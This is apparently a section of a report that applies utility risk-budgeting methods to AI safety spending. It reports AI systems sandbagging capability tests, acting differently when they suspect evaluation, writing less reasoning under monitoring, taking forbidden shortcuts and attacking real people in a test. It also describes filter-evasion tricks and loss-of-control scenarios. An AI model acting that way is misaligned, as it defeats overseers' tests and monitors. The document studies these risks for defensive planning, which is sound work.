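Infrastructure methods work best when the owner has many similar units, has seen some of them fail, can expect them to deteriorate slowly, and can inspect them without changing how they behave. Frequent misuse of AI meets some of these conditions, but hardly any of them hold for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and people can't stop it.

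| Condition | Wooden poles | Frequent misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many similar units | Thousands of poles | Many attackers and requests | A few models, whose copies share the same flaws |
| Observed failures | Recorded every year | Common but under-reported | Only minor incidents so far |
| Slow change | Over years | Over months | Over months |
| No reaction to inspection | Poles do not react | Attackers adapt to filters | A model may recognise a test |

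British power companies calibrate their formula against recorded failures. A developer could do something similar for misuse by forecasting how many accounts it will ban for fraud next quarter, then comparing the forecast with the actual number. The forecast would be imperfect because a better detector catches more accounts, but the developer could correct for this by running the old and new detectors side by side for a while.

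If one copy of a model would disobey in a certain situation, every other copy probably would too, so a model running on a million chips does not amount to a million independent units. A long record of safe operation is less reassuring for the model than for a million poles, unless the record includes the situations that matter.

Unlike worn-out equipment, attackers adapt to safeguards. After Anthropic introduced its first filters, testers learned to split a request into pieces hidden across a computer program, and to make the model answer in code words that only someone who had read the question would understand. Anthropic then built filters that check both sides of the conversation. After each change, earlier estimates of the share of attacks the filters missed were obsolete. A model that reacts to being tested would be harder to deal with, since its test results could look good when they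 should not.

### How fast an estimate ages

In the British methodology's worked example, the old pole's yearly chance of failure doubles about every 4.3 years. Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that the length of software tasks AI models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of tenfold growth per year.

The length of the tasks a model can complete can determine whether a scenario is possible at all, though it does not measure risk. Suppose an attack takes a skilled person 80 hours, and the best model in January completes half of all 10-hour tasks. Three doublings would bring that task length to 80 hours by late November. If a safety lead had given the scenario a negligible probability in January's budget, that estimate would be wrong before the budget period ended.

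SaferAI's own study became dated almost that fast. It used two levels of AI capability: the best available in October 2025, when a leading model solved 55 percent of the tasks in the Cybench benchmark, and a hypothetical level at which AI could solve all the tasks the study used. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had ruled out Cybench as a measure because models solved about 93 percent of it. Models had nearly reached the hypothetical level on that benchmark within nine months, although they still failed most tasks in the study's other benchmark.

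The speed of the trend is better established than its current level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's figures to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the task lengths 2.3 times too high or too low. In the example, an error that large would move the date by a little over four months in either direction.

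The trend may also predict real attacks less well than tidy test problems. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths projected on METR's scale with data from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the projected tasks were 33 times as long as those AI could handle inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those it could handle inside Google. The length of tasks AI could handle inside OpenAI also grew much more slowly from June to October than projected. If breaking into a company is more like messy office work than like a benchmark, AI could take much longer to become capable of the 80-hour attack.

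Annual risk estimates are too infrequent whichever side of this dispute is right. But updating them takes staff time. A Delphi study like SaferAI's takes weeks or months, and almost a full doubling could occur during one that lasts three months. It makes more sense to update the factors that change fastest, such as the chance of success, with every new model, and to review slower ones, such as the harm from a typical ransomware attack, once a year.

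### Misuse and loss of control

Estimates of misuse risk can improve over time because misuse keeps happening. If a developer expects 200 cases of a certain fraud and finds 600, it knows that something in its risk model is wrong. Developers have no such count for loss of control. Jackson and colleagues contrast AI with flooding, where actuaries can test their models against flood records. The catastrophes that AI risk models are meant to predict have not occurred, and nobody has documented the near misses well.

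*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) tries to get around this by scoring models for loss-of-control risk and testing whether the score predicts failures in contained scenarios. These cover four dangers:

- a model that develops its abilities beyond what its developers authorised
- a model that undermines other AI agents to gain an advantage
- a model that hides a secondary goal behind obedient answers
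- several models that cooperate to get around restrictions

If the score works, a developer could use it to spot that one model is worse than another. It would not give the yearly probability that the formula needs, because it relates behaviour in one test to behaviour in another, and neither test shows how often a real system will face such a situation.

If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, evaluators can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A company that uses the model for a million similar tasks a year could still see up to about 300 failures. To lower that limit to 3, the company would need a million tests without a failure, each as realistic as actual use. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way whether or not it detects signs of a test.

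Smaller incidents provide some data. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, investigators could learn which barriers failed and how long detection took. A developer could record every case in which a model gets around a restriction, including harmless ones, and check whether new safeguards make such cases rarer. The developer would still have to guess how many of these cases would have become catastrophes under worse conditions.

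### Whether rough numbers help

The usual alternative to estimating risk is to add certain safeguards when a model reaches a set threshold of dangerous capability. Murray and colleagues object that this approach never measures risk, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are enough. They also argue that publishing specific numbers, even poor ones, lets experts see exactly where they disagree.

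As with California's utilities, an estimate can get the total wrong and still rank the measures correctly. Jackson and colleagues add that consistent rankings across several models may matter more than an accurate figure for annual damage.

The experts at their workshop also gave reasons for caution. A detailed model can create a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor, and its conclusions may change completely within the plausible range of its inputs. Because it covers only some scenarios, its total is often a minimum estimate of the risk, which makes it a bad basis for declaring a system safe. Most models also treat their factors as independent, although a system that is good at writing malware is probably good at avoiding detection too. A model with ten factors has 45 pairs that might be related.

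If each of the formula's four factors could be three times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, the result could easily be wrong by a factor of nine. If all four are off by that much in the same direction, the result is wrong by a factor of 81.

How accurate a residual risk estimate needs to be depends on what the safety lead is comparing. Suppose one filter misses 5 percent of extortion attempts and another misses 10 percent. The first removes more risk whatever the number of attempts, their chance of success or the harm they do, because those factors are the same for both filters. Rough estimates of them are therefore good enough for this comparison. Only the missed share has to be accurate, and the developer can test that.

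Comparing a safeguard against extortion with one against loss of control is much harder, because the two have no factor in common. In the example at the start of this section, the safeguards removed $27 million of risk a year. Suppose a monitor on the company's own AI agents would halve the chance of a catastrophe costing $100 billion. The monitor removes more risk than the extortion safeguards only if the yearly chance of that catastrophe is above about 0.05 percent. Some experts would put the chance far higher and others far lower, and no existing test can show who is right. The safety lead can't choose between the two safeguards from this calculation alone, but can see from it that the choice depends on a judgement about how likely the catastrophe is.

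## Choosing mitigations under a smaller budget

When a budget shrinks, an infrastructure owner has to use its risk estimates to decide which work to keep. The usual tool is the *benefit-cost ratio*, the value of the risk a mitigation removes divided by its cost. A mitigation that costs $4 million and removes $6 million of risk over its lifetime has a ratio of 1.5. A ratio above one means that the risk removed is worth more than the mitigation costs.

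The ratio of benefit to cost depends on how the owner counts savings. Suppose a measure removes $10 million of risk, costs $8 million to build and saves $4 million in maintenance. If the owner subtracts the savings from the cost, the ratio is 10/4, or 2.5. If the owner adds them to the benefit, the ratio is 14/8, or 1.75. The net gain is $6 million either way, but a rival measure with a ratio of 2 would rank below this one under the first method and above it under the second. Southern California Edison (2026) told the CPUC in June that it wants to keep subtracting savings from the cost. The regulator is considering whether to set a standard method.

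Edison added that the ratio leaves out practical matters such as scarce resources and feasibility. It gave the example of cutting off power in dangerous weather, which looks attractive as a way to prevent fires but which the company tries to do as little as possible because of the hardship for customers. An AI developer could likewise block far more requests with little harm to itself, but its users would bear the loss.

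### Funding the list from the top

The Utility Reform Network, a consumer group, suggested a simple way to build a portfolio from these ratios. As the CPUC describes it, a utility first funds every programme that the law requires. It then ranks the tranches of the remaining programmes by ratio and funds them in order until the money runs out.

If legally required work is exempt, a budget cut falls entirely on optional work. For example, if the law requires 60 percent of spending, a 15 percent cut to the whole budget reduces optional spending by 37.5 percent. A safety lead should therefore check how much of a programme the law requires before exempting all of it.

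For the optional work, the rule gives the best possible result if two conditions hold. First, the projects' effects must add up, meaning that funding one doesn't change how much risk another removes. Second, the owner must be able to fund part of a project and get the same share of its benefit. Moving a dollar to a project lower on the list would then remove less risk.

Small projects come close to being perfectly divisible. *Risk-Based Multi-Objective Cross-Asset Budget Planning and Allocation Framework* (Poudel, 2021) presents a tool that ranks water mains and pumping-station equipment in Sugar Land, Texas, by their yearly ratios and compares budgets of $3 million and $5 million a year. If the effects add, the rule falls short of the best portfolio by no more than the benefit of the first project that does not fit. This loss is small for a city that replaces individual pumps and lengths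 of pipe. It could be much larger for an AI safety team with a dozen large programmes, where a single programme might account for a fifth of the risk the team removes.

### When a small cut removes the best project

Three hypothetical projects show how large the error can be. Project A uses 6 units of budget and removes 9 units of risk, a ratio of 1.5. Projects B and C each use 5 and remove 7, a ratio of 1.4.

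| Budget | Best choice | Risk removed | Choice by ranking | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | A, B and C | 23 | A, B and C | 23 |
| 11 | A and B | 16 | A and B | 16 |
| 10 | B and C | 14 | A only | 9 |

With 11 to spend, the ranking gives the best choice. With 10, following it funds A and leaves 4 unspent, because neither B nor C fits in the remainder. The best choice is then to drop A, even though it has the highest ratio, and fund B and C. The 9 percent cut reverses the decisions on A and C without any new information about either. If stopping A or starting C adds a cost, the owner should include it in the comparison.

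If the projects were divisible, the owner could fund A and four-fifths of B and remove 14.6. No set of whole projects can remove more, so 14.6 is an upper limit. A safety lead whose plan removes 14 could gain at most 0.6 by searching further, but one whose plan removes 9 should keep looking.

The town with three worn bridges would have the same problem if its $1 million budget fell to $900,000. The weight limit on the river bridge costs $100,000 and removes $50,000 of risk a year, over three times as much per dollar as the $900,000 repair of the mill bridge. If the town followed the ranking, it would fund the weight limit first, and the remaining $800,000 would not cover any repair. Its residual risk would be $350,000 a year. Repairing the mill bridge instead would leave $265,000.

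The CPUC's staff pointed out that a whole portfolio can have an excellent ratio because it is small and cheap, yet still leave most of the risk in place. An owner who wants the lowest residual risk has to maximise the total risk reduction that the budget can buy, rather than the ratio.

Ratios can also mislead when two measures compete for the same asset. A utility can reduce the fire risk from a bare overhead line by replacing it with insulated wire (*covered conductor*) or by burying it. *SCE's Post-Filing 2026 Risk Assessment and Mitigation Phase (RAMP) Workshop* (2026), a presentation by Southern California Edison on its latest risk filing, includes a flow chart for choosing the option with the higher ratio for each stretch of line, or leaving the line bare if no option has a ratio above one.

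In one of the presentation's illustrations, covering has a ratio of 2.5 and burying a ratio of 2.0, so the chart selects covering. Suppose covering costs $1 million a mile and burying costs $4 million.

| | Cost per mile | Ratio | Risk removed per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover | $1 million | 2.5 | $2.5 million |
| Bury | $4 million | 2.0 | $8 million |
| Extra for burying | $3 million | 1.83 | $5.5 million |

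The extra $3 million for burying removes another $5.5 million of risk, or $1.83 per dollar. The utility should bury the line unless another use of the money would remove more risk per dollar, such as covering other bare lines at $2.50 per dollar. A smaller budget usually leaves better alternatives unfunded, so a cut tends to favour the cheaper version of a measure. The flow chart compares only the two ratios, so its result would be the same at any budget.

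### Compute and staff as separate limits

An AI safety lead has two budgets. Each candidate mitigation *i* removes an amount of risk *r*, uses an amount of compute *c* and needs a number of staff *s*. The variable *x* is 1 if the safety lead funds the mitigation and 0 if not. With *C* units of compute and *S* people available, the problem is:

Maximise r₁x₁ + r₂x₂ + … + rₙxₙ

subject to:

c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ ≤ C

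s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + sₙxₙ ≤ S

each x is 0 or 1

For mandatory work, the safety lead sets *x* to 1 in advance. If two mitigations are alternatives, the safety lead adds a condition that their *x* values can't add up to more than 1. If two mitigations overlap, the safety lead can enter the pair as a separate option with its combined effect.

With 20 candidates there are about a million possible sets. An ordinary computer can check them all in seconds, so the hard part for an AI developer is estimating *r*.

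In a simple example of the two limits, a developer has 30 units of compute and 20 people, and can choose from many mitigations of two kinds. Each classifier guards one product, and each investigation desk looks into one type of misuse. The effects of the chosen mitigations add together.

| | Compute | People | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 3 units | 1 | $9 million |
| One investigation desk | 1 unit | 2 | $8 million |

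The best plan is eight classifiers and six desks. They use exactly 30 units of compute and 20 people, and remove $120 million of risk.

The *shadow price* of a resource is the additional risk reduction from one more unit of it. When both resources run out, as they do here, the resources that each funded activity uses must be worth exactly the risk it removes:

3 × price of compute + 1 × price of staff = $9 million

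1 × price of compute + 2 × price of staff = $8 million

In the solution, a unit of compute is worth $2 million and a person is worth $3 million. If the developer loses one person, the best plan removes about $3 million less. This figure is exact only if the developer can run part of a classifier or a desk, but it is a good estimate when there are many classifiers and desks.

Shadow prices also give a quick test for new proposals. An audit that needs four units of compute and four people would take resources worth 4 × $2 million + 4 × $3 million = $20 million from other work. If the audit would remove less than $20 million of risk, the safety lead should turn it down.

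Suppose the finance department combines the two resources into a single budget of $50 million, because a unit of compute and a person each cost $1 million a year. A desk then costs $3 million and removes about $2.70 of risk per dollar, while a classifier costs $4 million and removes $2.25 per dollar. A plan based on money alone would fund 16 desks, which need 32 people. With only 20 people, the developer could staff ten desks. They would remove $80 million of risk, a third less than the best plan, and 20 units of compute would go unused.

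The money figure is misleading because a person and a unit of compute count as equally scarce in it. At the shadow prices, a person is worth one and a half times as much as a unit of compute.

A shadow price applies only over a limited range. In this example, the shadow price of compute stays at $2 million until the developer has 60 units. At that point, the best plan puts all 20 people on classifiers, and more compute adds nothing.

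Shadow prices become even less regular when there are only a few large projects. With A, B and C, raising the budget from 10 to 11 removes 2 more units of risk. Raising it from 11 to 15 removes no more risk, and raising it from 15 to 16 removes another 7 units. A safety lead in that position should solve the problem again at several budgets and see where the plan changes.

### California's four budgets

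In August 2025 the CPUC required the large utilities to do something similar. Each utility must add up the forecast cost of its proposed safety work, then find the portfolio that removes the most risk at 85, 90, 95 and 100 percent of that cost. It must choose across all its major risks at once, so money can move from cyberattack mitigations to wildfire mitigations if it would remove more risk there. It may also submit portfolios that divide the money among risks as it chooses, but it must justify each share.

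The CPUC's staff based their proposal on the work of Harry Markowitz, the economist who founded modern portfolio theory. Markowitz showed investors how to find the mix of assets with the highest expected return at each level of risk. These mixes form a curve called the *efficient frontier*. Staff wanted utilities to draw a similar curve for safety measures, but the utilities objected to the comparison.

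PG&E argued that staff had misunderstood Markowitz. His theory weighs return against a measure of risk, such as how widely returns vary, while the staff proposal compared only expected benefits with costs. PG&E also said that an investor can buy any fraction of an asset but a utility cannot sensibly carry out a fraction of a mitigation, and that choosing among whole units takes far more computing. The Sempra companies said that different aspects of safety risk are not interchangeable, that the law dictates much of their work, and that utilities have less data than financial markets. Edison said it already presented three portfolios and that people would disagree about which was "optimal".

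The CPUC agreed that the theory does not apply literally, but found it a helpful way to think about the choice. It replied to Edison that none of the three existing portfolios came from optimisation. It then adopted a simpler model, proposed by The Utility Reform Network, that needs no financial theory. In this model, each mitigation is either included or left out, and the goal is to remove as much risk as possible within the budget.

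PG&E's point about fractions is correct, but it supports the CPUC's approach. A ranking fails because projects come in whole units, so an owner with large projects has more reason to compare whole portfolios. PG&E's other criticism still applies to the adopted rule. Investors diversify because some assets hold their value when others fall, but a rule that only adds up expected risk reductions does not count the benefit of combining safeguards that are unlikely to fail together.

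The rule has two weaknesses that matter for an AI developer. First, the only limit it requires is on money. Utilities may cite a labour shortage to explain why they chose a different portfolio, but they do not have to include staff in the calculation. Second, each utility sets the budget from which the cuts are calculated. If it needs $1 billion and asks for $1.2 billion, its "85 percent" portfolio costs $1.02 billion, which is no real cut. The Utility Reform Network (2026) has asked the CPUC to limit this freedom and to extend the portfolios to all the spending it regulates.

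The group also objects to the extra weight that utilities give to large losses. This weighting differs between companies and often raises the ratios. If it raised every ratio by the same proportion, it would not change which projects fit a fixed budget, but more ratios would exceed one, which helps a utility argue for a larger budget. The group wants the unweighted ratio to be the default.

### Edison's first attempt

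Edison was the first utility to respond to the new rule, with a filing in May 2026. According to the CPUC, the filing is the first step towards the company's funding request for 2029 to 2032, which is due in May 2027. Edison put the results for the four budgets in its supporting workpapers. Its June presentation gives their location but no figures.

The presentation does compare three plans for wildfire.

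| | Proposed | Alternative 1 | Alternative 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles to bury | 189 | 120 | 227 |
| Miles to cover | 455 | 751 | 455 |
| Miles left bare | About 236 | 0 | About 236 |
| Cost | $1,357 million | About the same | $1,527 million |
| Modelled risk reduction | Middle | Lowest | Highest |

The first alternative removes less risk for the same money than the plan that leaves 236 miles bare. It sounds safer because it covers every remaining bare line in the areas with high fire risk, but it pays for the extra covering by burying 69 fewer miles. A safety lead who spreads monitoring thinly over every product could make the same mistake.

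The second alternative removes the most risk, but its 38 extra buried miles cost about $4.5 million each, and Edison doubts that it could do the work. Neither alternative costs less than the proposal, so the comparison cannot show what Edison would drop if its budget were cut. The four budget scenarios are meant to show that.

How Edison groups its lines also affects the result. In one of its illustrations, a circuit has five bare sections. If Edison decides on each section separately, it buries two, covers two and leaves one bare. If it decides on the circuit as a whole, it buries all five because burying has a slightly higher average ratio than covering, 1.7 against 1.6. One of those five sections has a ratio of only 0.7 for burying. Working on a whole circuit may save crews repeat visits, but the average doesn't show the weak section. Similarly, a safety lead who enters "red-teaming" as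 a single item cannot find out that two of its ten exercises are poor value.

The presentation also appears to treat maintenance inconsistently. It puts annual upkeep at $62,000 a mile for a bare line, $47,000 for a covered line and $7,000 for a buried line, so a buried line is $40,000 cheaper to maintain than a covered one. For a buried line, however, Edison also subtracts the $55,000 saving compared with a bare line from the $7,000 upkeep, and enters a cost of minus $48,000. For a covered line, it enters the full $47,000 without subtracting the $15,000 saving. This widens the gap to $95,000 a mile in favour of burying. If such amounts recur for decades, they could change which option has the higher ratio.

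Outsiders need time and access to the calculations to find such problems. By 24 June, the CPUC's staff had sent Edison 237 questions. The CPUC's *Assigned Commissioner's Scoping Memo and Ruling* (2026) lists as open issues whether the four portfolios comply with the rule and whether outsiders can check the results. It schedules the staff's evaluation for 23 October and the last round of comments for 12 December 2026, with a proposed decision to follow within 90 days.

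### What Edison did after a real cut

Edison has also had to respond to an actual cut. It asked to bury 685 miles of line between 2025 and 2028, but in September 2025 the CPUC allowed 212, 69 percent less. The CPUC approved all 1,250 miles of covered conductor that Edison had asked for, and added 403 miles to make up for part of the reduction in burying.

In April 2026 Southern California Edison (2026) asked the state's wildfire safety office to change its approved plan for 2026 to 2028 accordingly. Projected spending on the whole plan would fall by 30 percent, from $6.3 billion to $4.4 billion. The forecasts for burying and covering would change as follows.

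| 2026–2028 | Approved plan | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Burying | 260 miles | 155 miles |
| Covering | 440 miles | 775 miles |
| Risk reduction from burying | 1.91% | 1.27% |
| Risk reduction from covering | 0.47% | 1.32% |
| Both together | 2.38% | 2.59% |
| Edison's efficiency score for burying | 1,468 | 1,679 |
| Edison's efficiency score for covering | 1,254 | 2,123 |

The two mileage figures for burying lines measure different things. The approved plan's figure is the overhead miles Edison would remove, while the new plan's figure is the underground miles it would install, which are usually longer. In 2025 Edison installed 57 underground miles to replace 45 overhead miles. At that rate, the new target would replace about 122 overhead miles, which is a reduction of 53 percent rather than the 40 percent implied by the table.

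Even so, Edison expects burying and covering together to remove slightly more risk by 2028 than before, partly because it would cover 335 more miles, including dangerous lines it had meant to bury. Those lines also explain much of the rise in covering's score, which measures the risk removed for the money spent. Covering scored below burying in the approved plan and scores well above it in the new one, although the wire works no better. A programme's score depends on which assets the owner assigns to it, so a safety lead should recalculate the scores after a cut instead of reusing the old ranking.

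These forecasts come from Edison's own model and do not show that the funding cut was harmless. The approved plan already called for burying far fewer miles of power lines than the 685 Edison had requested, so the comparison leaves out part of what the company gave up.

The combined figure also doesn't show the change in who bears the risk. Edison had expected to lower the risk score of a circuit called Paradise from 1.12 to 0.24 by the end of 2028, but now expects to lower it only to 0.37. It had expected the score of another circuit, Ute, to stay close to 0.08, but now expects it to fall to 0.03 because Edison would cover part of the line.

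By Edison's estimates, covering a line also removes only 60 percent of its risk, while burying it removes 97 percent. Burying a covered line later would remove only another 37 percent of the original risk, but Edison would still have to pay for the burying. The second alternative in its May filing would bury covered lines in some of the most dangerous areas. The cheaper measure can still be the right choice after a cut, but a safety lead who chooses it should record that the better measure will be harder to justify later.

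Edison's response faced other limits besides money. The company has permission to cover 1,653 miles of line from 2025 to 2028 but plans to cover only 1,481, about 90 percent. Engineers have to redesign projects they had planned as underground lines, and environmental and seasonal restrictions limit when crews can work in some areas. Edison's target for burying lines also depends on an executive order that suspended some environmental permit rules. An AI developer that replaces a cancelled project with a cheaper one may face a similar delay if the same few engineers have to do the redesign.

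The CPUC also refused to fund a programme that helped disabled customers prepare for and get through power cuts, because it considered the programme a duplicate of other support. Edison is closing the programme, but found that some of its services were not available elsewhere and is looking for another way to pay for a few of them.

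## Mitigations that overlap or fail together

Ranking mitigations by benefit-cost ratio assumes that their effects add up. They often do not, which is one reason the CPUC's staff wanted utilities to compare whole portfolios. Two mitigations have *diminishing returns* if each leaves less for the other to do, and *synergy* if each makes the other more effective. In a *common-cause failure*, one cause disables several mitigations at once, so a backup can fail just when the team needs it.

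### Covered wires and trimmed trees

The staff illustrates diminishing returns with a stretch of power line that a utility can protect by insulating the wires, clearing the vegetation around them, or both. Suppose the line carries $10 million of fire risk a year, half from branches that touch the wires and half from other causes. Clearing prevents 60 percent of the branch fires. Insulation prevents 80 percent of the branch fires and 40 percent of the others.

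| Option | Branch risk removed | Other risk removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear vegetation | $3 million | None | $3 million |
| Insulate wires | $4 million | $2 million | $6 million |
| Do both | $4.6 million | $2 million | $6.6 million |

Clearing branches reduces losses by $3 million on a bare line but by only $0.6 million on an insulated one, because insulation already prevents most branch fires. If clearing costs $1 million a year, it is well worth the money on a bare line but not on an insulated one.

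Listing clearing and insulation separately would suggest a total benefit of $9 million. To avoid this, the CPUC assesses them as a *mitigation group*, meaning two or more mitigations treated as one unit because their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. A portfolio can then contain clearing, insulation or the group, but not clearing and insulation as separate items. The number of options grows quickly, from three with two overlapping mitigations to 1,023 with ten, so a safety lead should group only mitigations that act on the same part of the same threat.

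Mitigations that strengthen each other should also be evaluated together. A monitor that flags suspicious accounts and the staff who investigate them achieve little without each other. Suppose the monitor alone removes $1 million of risk, the investigators alone remove $2 million, and together they remove $10 million. Both would look weak if scored separately. This is a particular danger when one manager cuts compute and another cuts staff, because one may keep the monitor after the other has cut the investigators, or vice versa.

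A safety lead could instead score each mitigation by what the team would lose without it. That works for a single cut, but not for several at once. If two filters catch nearly the same requests, each scores low because the other would still be there, and a team that cuts both for their low scores loses the protection. Anthropic ended its routine checks of training data on the grounds that existing reviews caught the same problems, but that reason holds only as long as those reviews continue. A team that drops a duplicate should record which activity it now relies on and protect that activity in the next round of cuts.

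### Why no fixed ranking works

Cox, the critic of risk matrices, has also argued that scoring items one by one cannot produce a good portfolio when their benefits are correlated. More accurate scores would not fix this, because an item's value depends on what else the budget owner funds.

For example, a developer might face ten equally harmful kinds of attack, numbered 1 to 10, and be able to choose from three safeguards that require the same compute and staff time.

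| Safeguards funded | Attacks stopped | Number stopped |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 to 8 | 6 |
| B | 1 to 5 | 5 |
| C | 6 to 10 | 5 |
| A and B | 1 to 8 | 8 |
| A and C | 3 to 10 | 8 |
| B and C | 1 to 10 | 10 |

The best choice is A if the developer can afford one safeguard, but B and C if it can afford two. No single ranking can produce both choices, because any ranking that starts with A includes A at every budget. If the budget falls from two safeguards to one, the developer should replace B and C with A, unless switching costs more than blocking the extra attack is worth.

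### The beta-factor model

In that example the developer knows which attacks each safeguard misses. Usually a team knows only how often each one fails, and has to estimate how often they fail together. Nuclear engineers have long had this problem with backup pumps and generators. A plant may have several of each, but one flood, design flaw or maintenance error can disable them all. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the tsunami knocked out nearly all the backup generators.

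The simplest way to allow for this is the *beta-factor model*. It splits the failures of a component into those with a cause of their own and those with a shared cause. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page in a manual for reliability software, gives the central assumption: when the common cause occurs, every component in the group fails. For two identical components, the formula is:

Chance that both fail = β × Q + [(1 − β) × Q]²

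Q is the chance that one component fails, and β is the share of its failures that have a common cause. PTC's version of the formula leaves out the squared term, which covers two independent failures that coincide. Leaving it out makes almost no difference for a pump that fails once in a thousand attempts, but it matters for AI safeguards, which may miss one attack in ten.

Consider two such safeguards against a threat that would do $100 million of harm a year without them. Either one alone would reduce that to $10 million.

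| Share of failures with a common cause | Attacks both miss | Risk left with both | Risk removed by adding the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | $1 million | $9 million |
| One fifth | 2.6% | $2.6 million | $7.4 million |
| Four fifths | 8% | $8 million | $2 million |
| All | 10% | $10 million | None |

A second safeguard that costs $3 million a year is worth keeping if less than about 69 percent of the failures are shared. Cutting it would nearly quadruple the remaining risk if a fifth of the failures were shared, but would raise the risk by only a quarter if four fifths were. In the latter case, the money would probably be better spent elsewhere. Robinson's comparison of AI companies with nuclear plants therefore supports paying for a backup only if it can survive what disables the main safeguard.

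Adding more layers does not solve the problem. If a fifth of failures are shared, a third identical safeguard lowers the missed share from 2.6 to 2.05 percent, and further copies cannot bring it below 2 percent. This floor follows from the assumption that a common cause disables every safeguard. Engineers also use more detailed models, such as the alpha-factor model, that assign separate probabilities to two, three or more components failing together, but these need more data.

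A weaker safeguard of a different kind can be the better backup. If the first safeguard misses 10 percent of attacks, adding one that misses 30 percent but fails independently cuts the missed share to 3 percent. Adding a near-copy that misses only 10 percent, but shares four fifths of its failures with the first, cuts it only to 8 percent. A safety lead who compares the two backups by their individual test scores would choose the near-copy, even though adding it leaves more attacks missed.

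Shared failures matter even when safeguards protect against different threats. Suppose each of two safeguards fails in one year out of ten, and each failure costs $100 million. The expected loss is $20 million a year whether or not they fail together. But the worst tenth of years cost $110 million on average if the failures are independent, and $200 million if they always coincide. The CPUC's portfolio rule would not account for this difference if a utility measured risk by expected value.

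### Evaluation awareness as a common cause

AI developers face a possible common cause of failure that pumps don't have. Evaluators learn about a model by watching what it does in situations they set up. If the model recognises those situations as tests and acts differently, many of their results can be wrong at the same time. O'Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness* that a model could do worse on purpose in tests of dangerous abilities, and appear more cooperative than it is in tests of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend). Either behaviour would make the model look safer than it is.

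Different activities depend on the model's natural behaviour to different degrees.

| Activity | How evaluation awareness could affect it |
|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | The model may hold back, so testers underestimate it |
| Alignment tests | The model may act as it thinks the testers want |
| Red-teaming of the model's own conduct | The model may behave well because it suspects a staged scenario |
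| Red-teaming of a separate filter | Little direct effect, since testers attack the filter |
| Monitoring in use | Little direct effect, but a team that tuned its monitor on staged cases may have tuned it on unusual behaviour |
| Interpretability | Tools may detect the awareness, but researchers often use them on the same staged cases |

Reported rates of evaluation awareness have risen quickly. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Hobbhahn, who runs the deception-testing organization Apollo Research, put the rate at 1 to 2 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 percent for later experimental models. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026), Chow reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

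The UK's AI Security Institute reported on 2 December 2026 that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases (also reported in 凤凰网, 2026, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

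The same report describes a second weakness that monitors, alignment tests and incident investigations share. They all use the reasoning that a model writes down, so they lose information if it writes less. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take up to about 6 minutes. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when they knew they were being monitored. According to 凤凰网, the institute still considers monitoring useful, especially against behaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves.

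### Whether awareness changes behaviour

The 96 percent is not an estimate of β, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to count the cases in which awareness matters. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of the company's automated audits, and a judge scored how far awareness had shaped the model's behavior. For Mythos 5.2, the judge linked awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a safety lead knows that many test results may be off but cannot correct them.

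Experiments at OpenAI suggest that a model's beliefs about a safety test can make its results better or worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. The models with the largest gaps between tests and real use also guessed the test's purpose wrongly most often. A developer that relied on such tests might spend money on a problem that is smaller in real use.

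Other evidence points to the more dangerous error. Hobbhahn reports that models did more covert harm when researchers suppressed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers strengthened it. In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7 percent of attempts, down from 34 percent. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The result may also be more consistent with OpenAI's than it seems, because the added line hinted at what the test measured as well as stating that it was a test.

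Models can also be wrong about being in a test. In July 2026, during one of the UK institute's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thought nothing was real. Good behaviour is weaker evidence, since a model that suspects a test may be behaving well because of that suspicion.

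### What this means for a cut to testing

Suppose a developer runs three behavioural tests for a dangerous tendency. A model with this tendency has a 20 percent chance of recognising all three as tests and behaving well. Otherwise, each test independently has a 10 percent chance of missing the tendency.

| Methods kept | Chance of missing the tendency |
|---|---|
| One behavioural test | 28% |
| Two behavioural tests | 20.8% |
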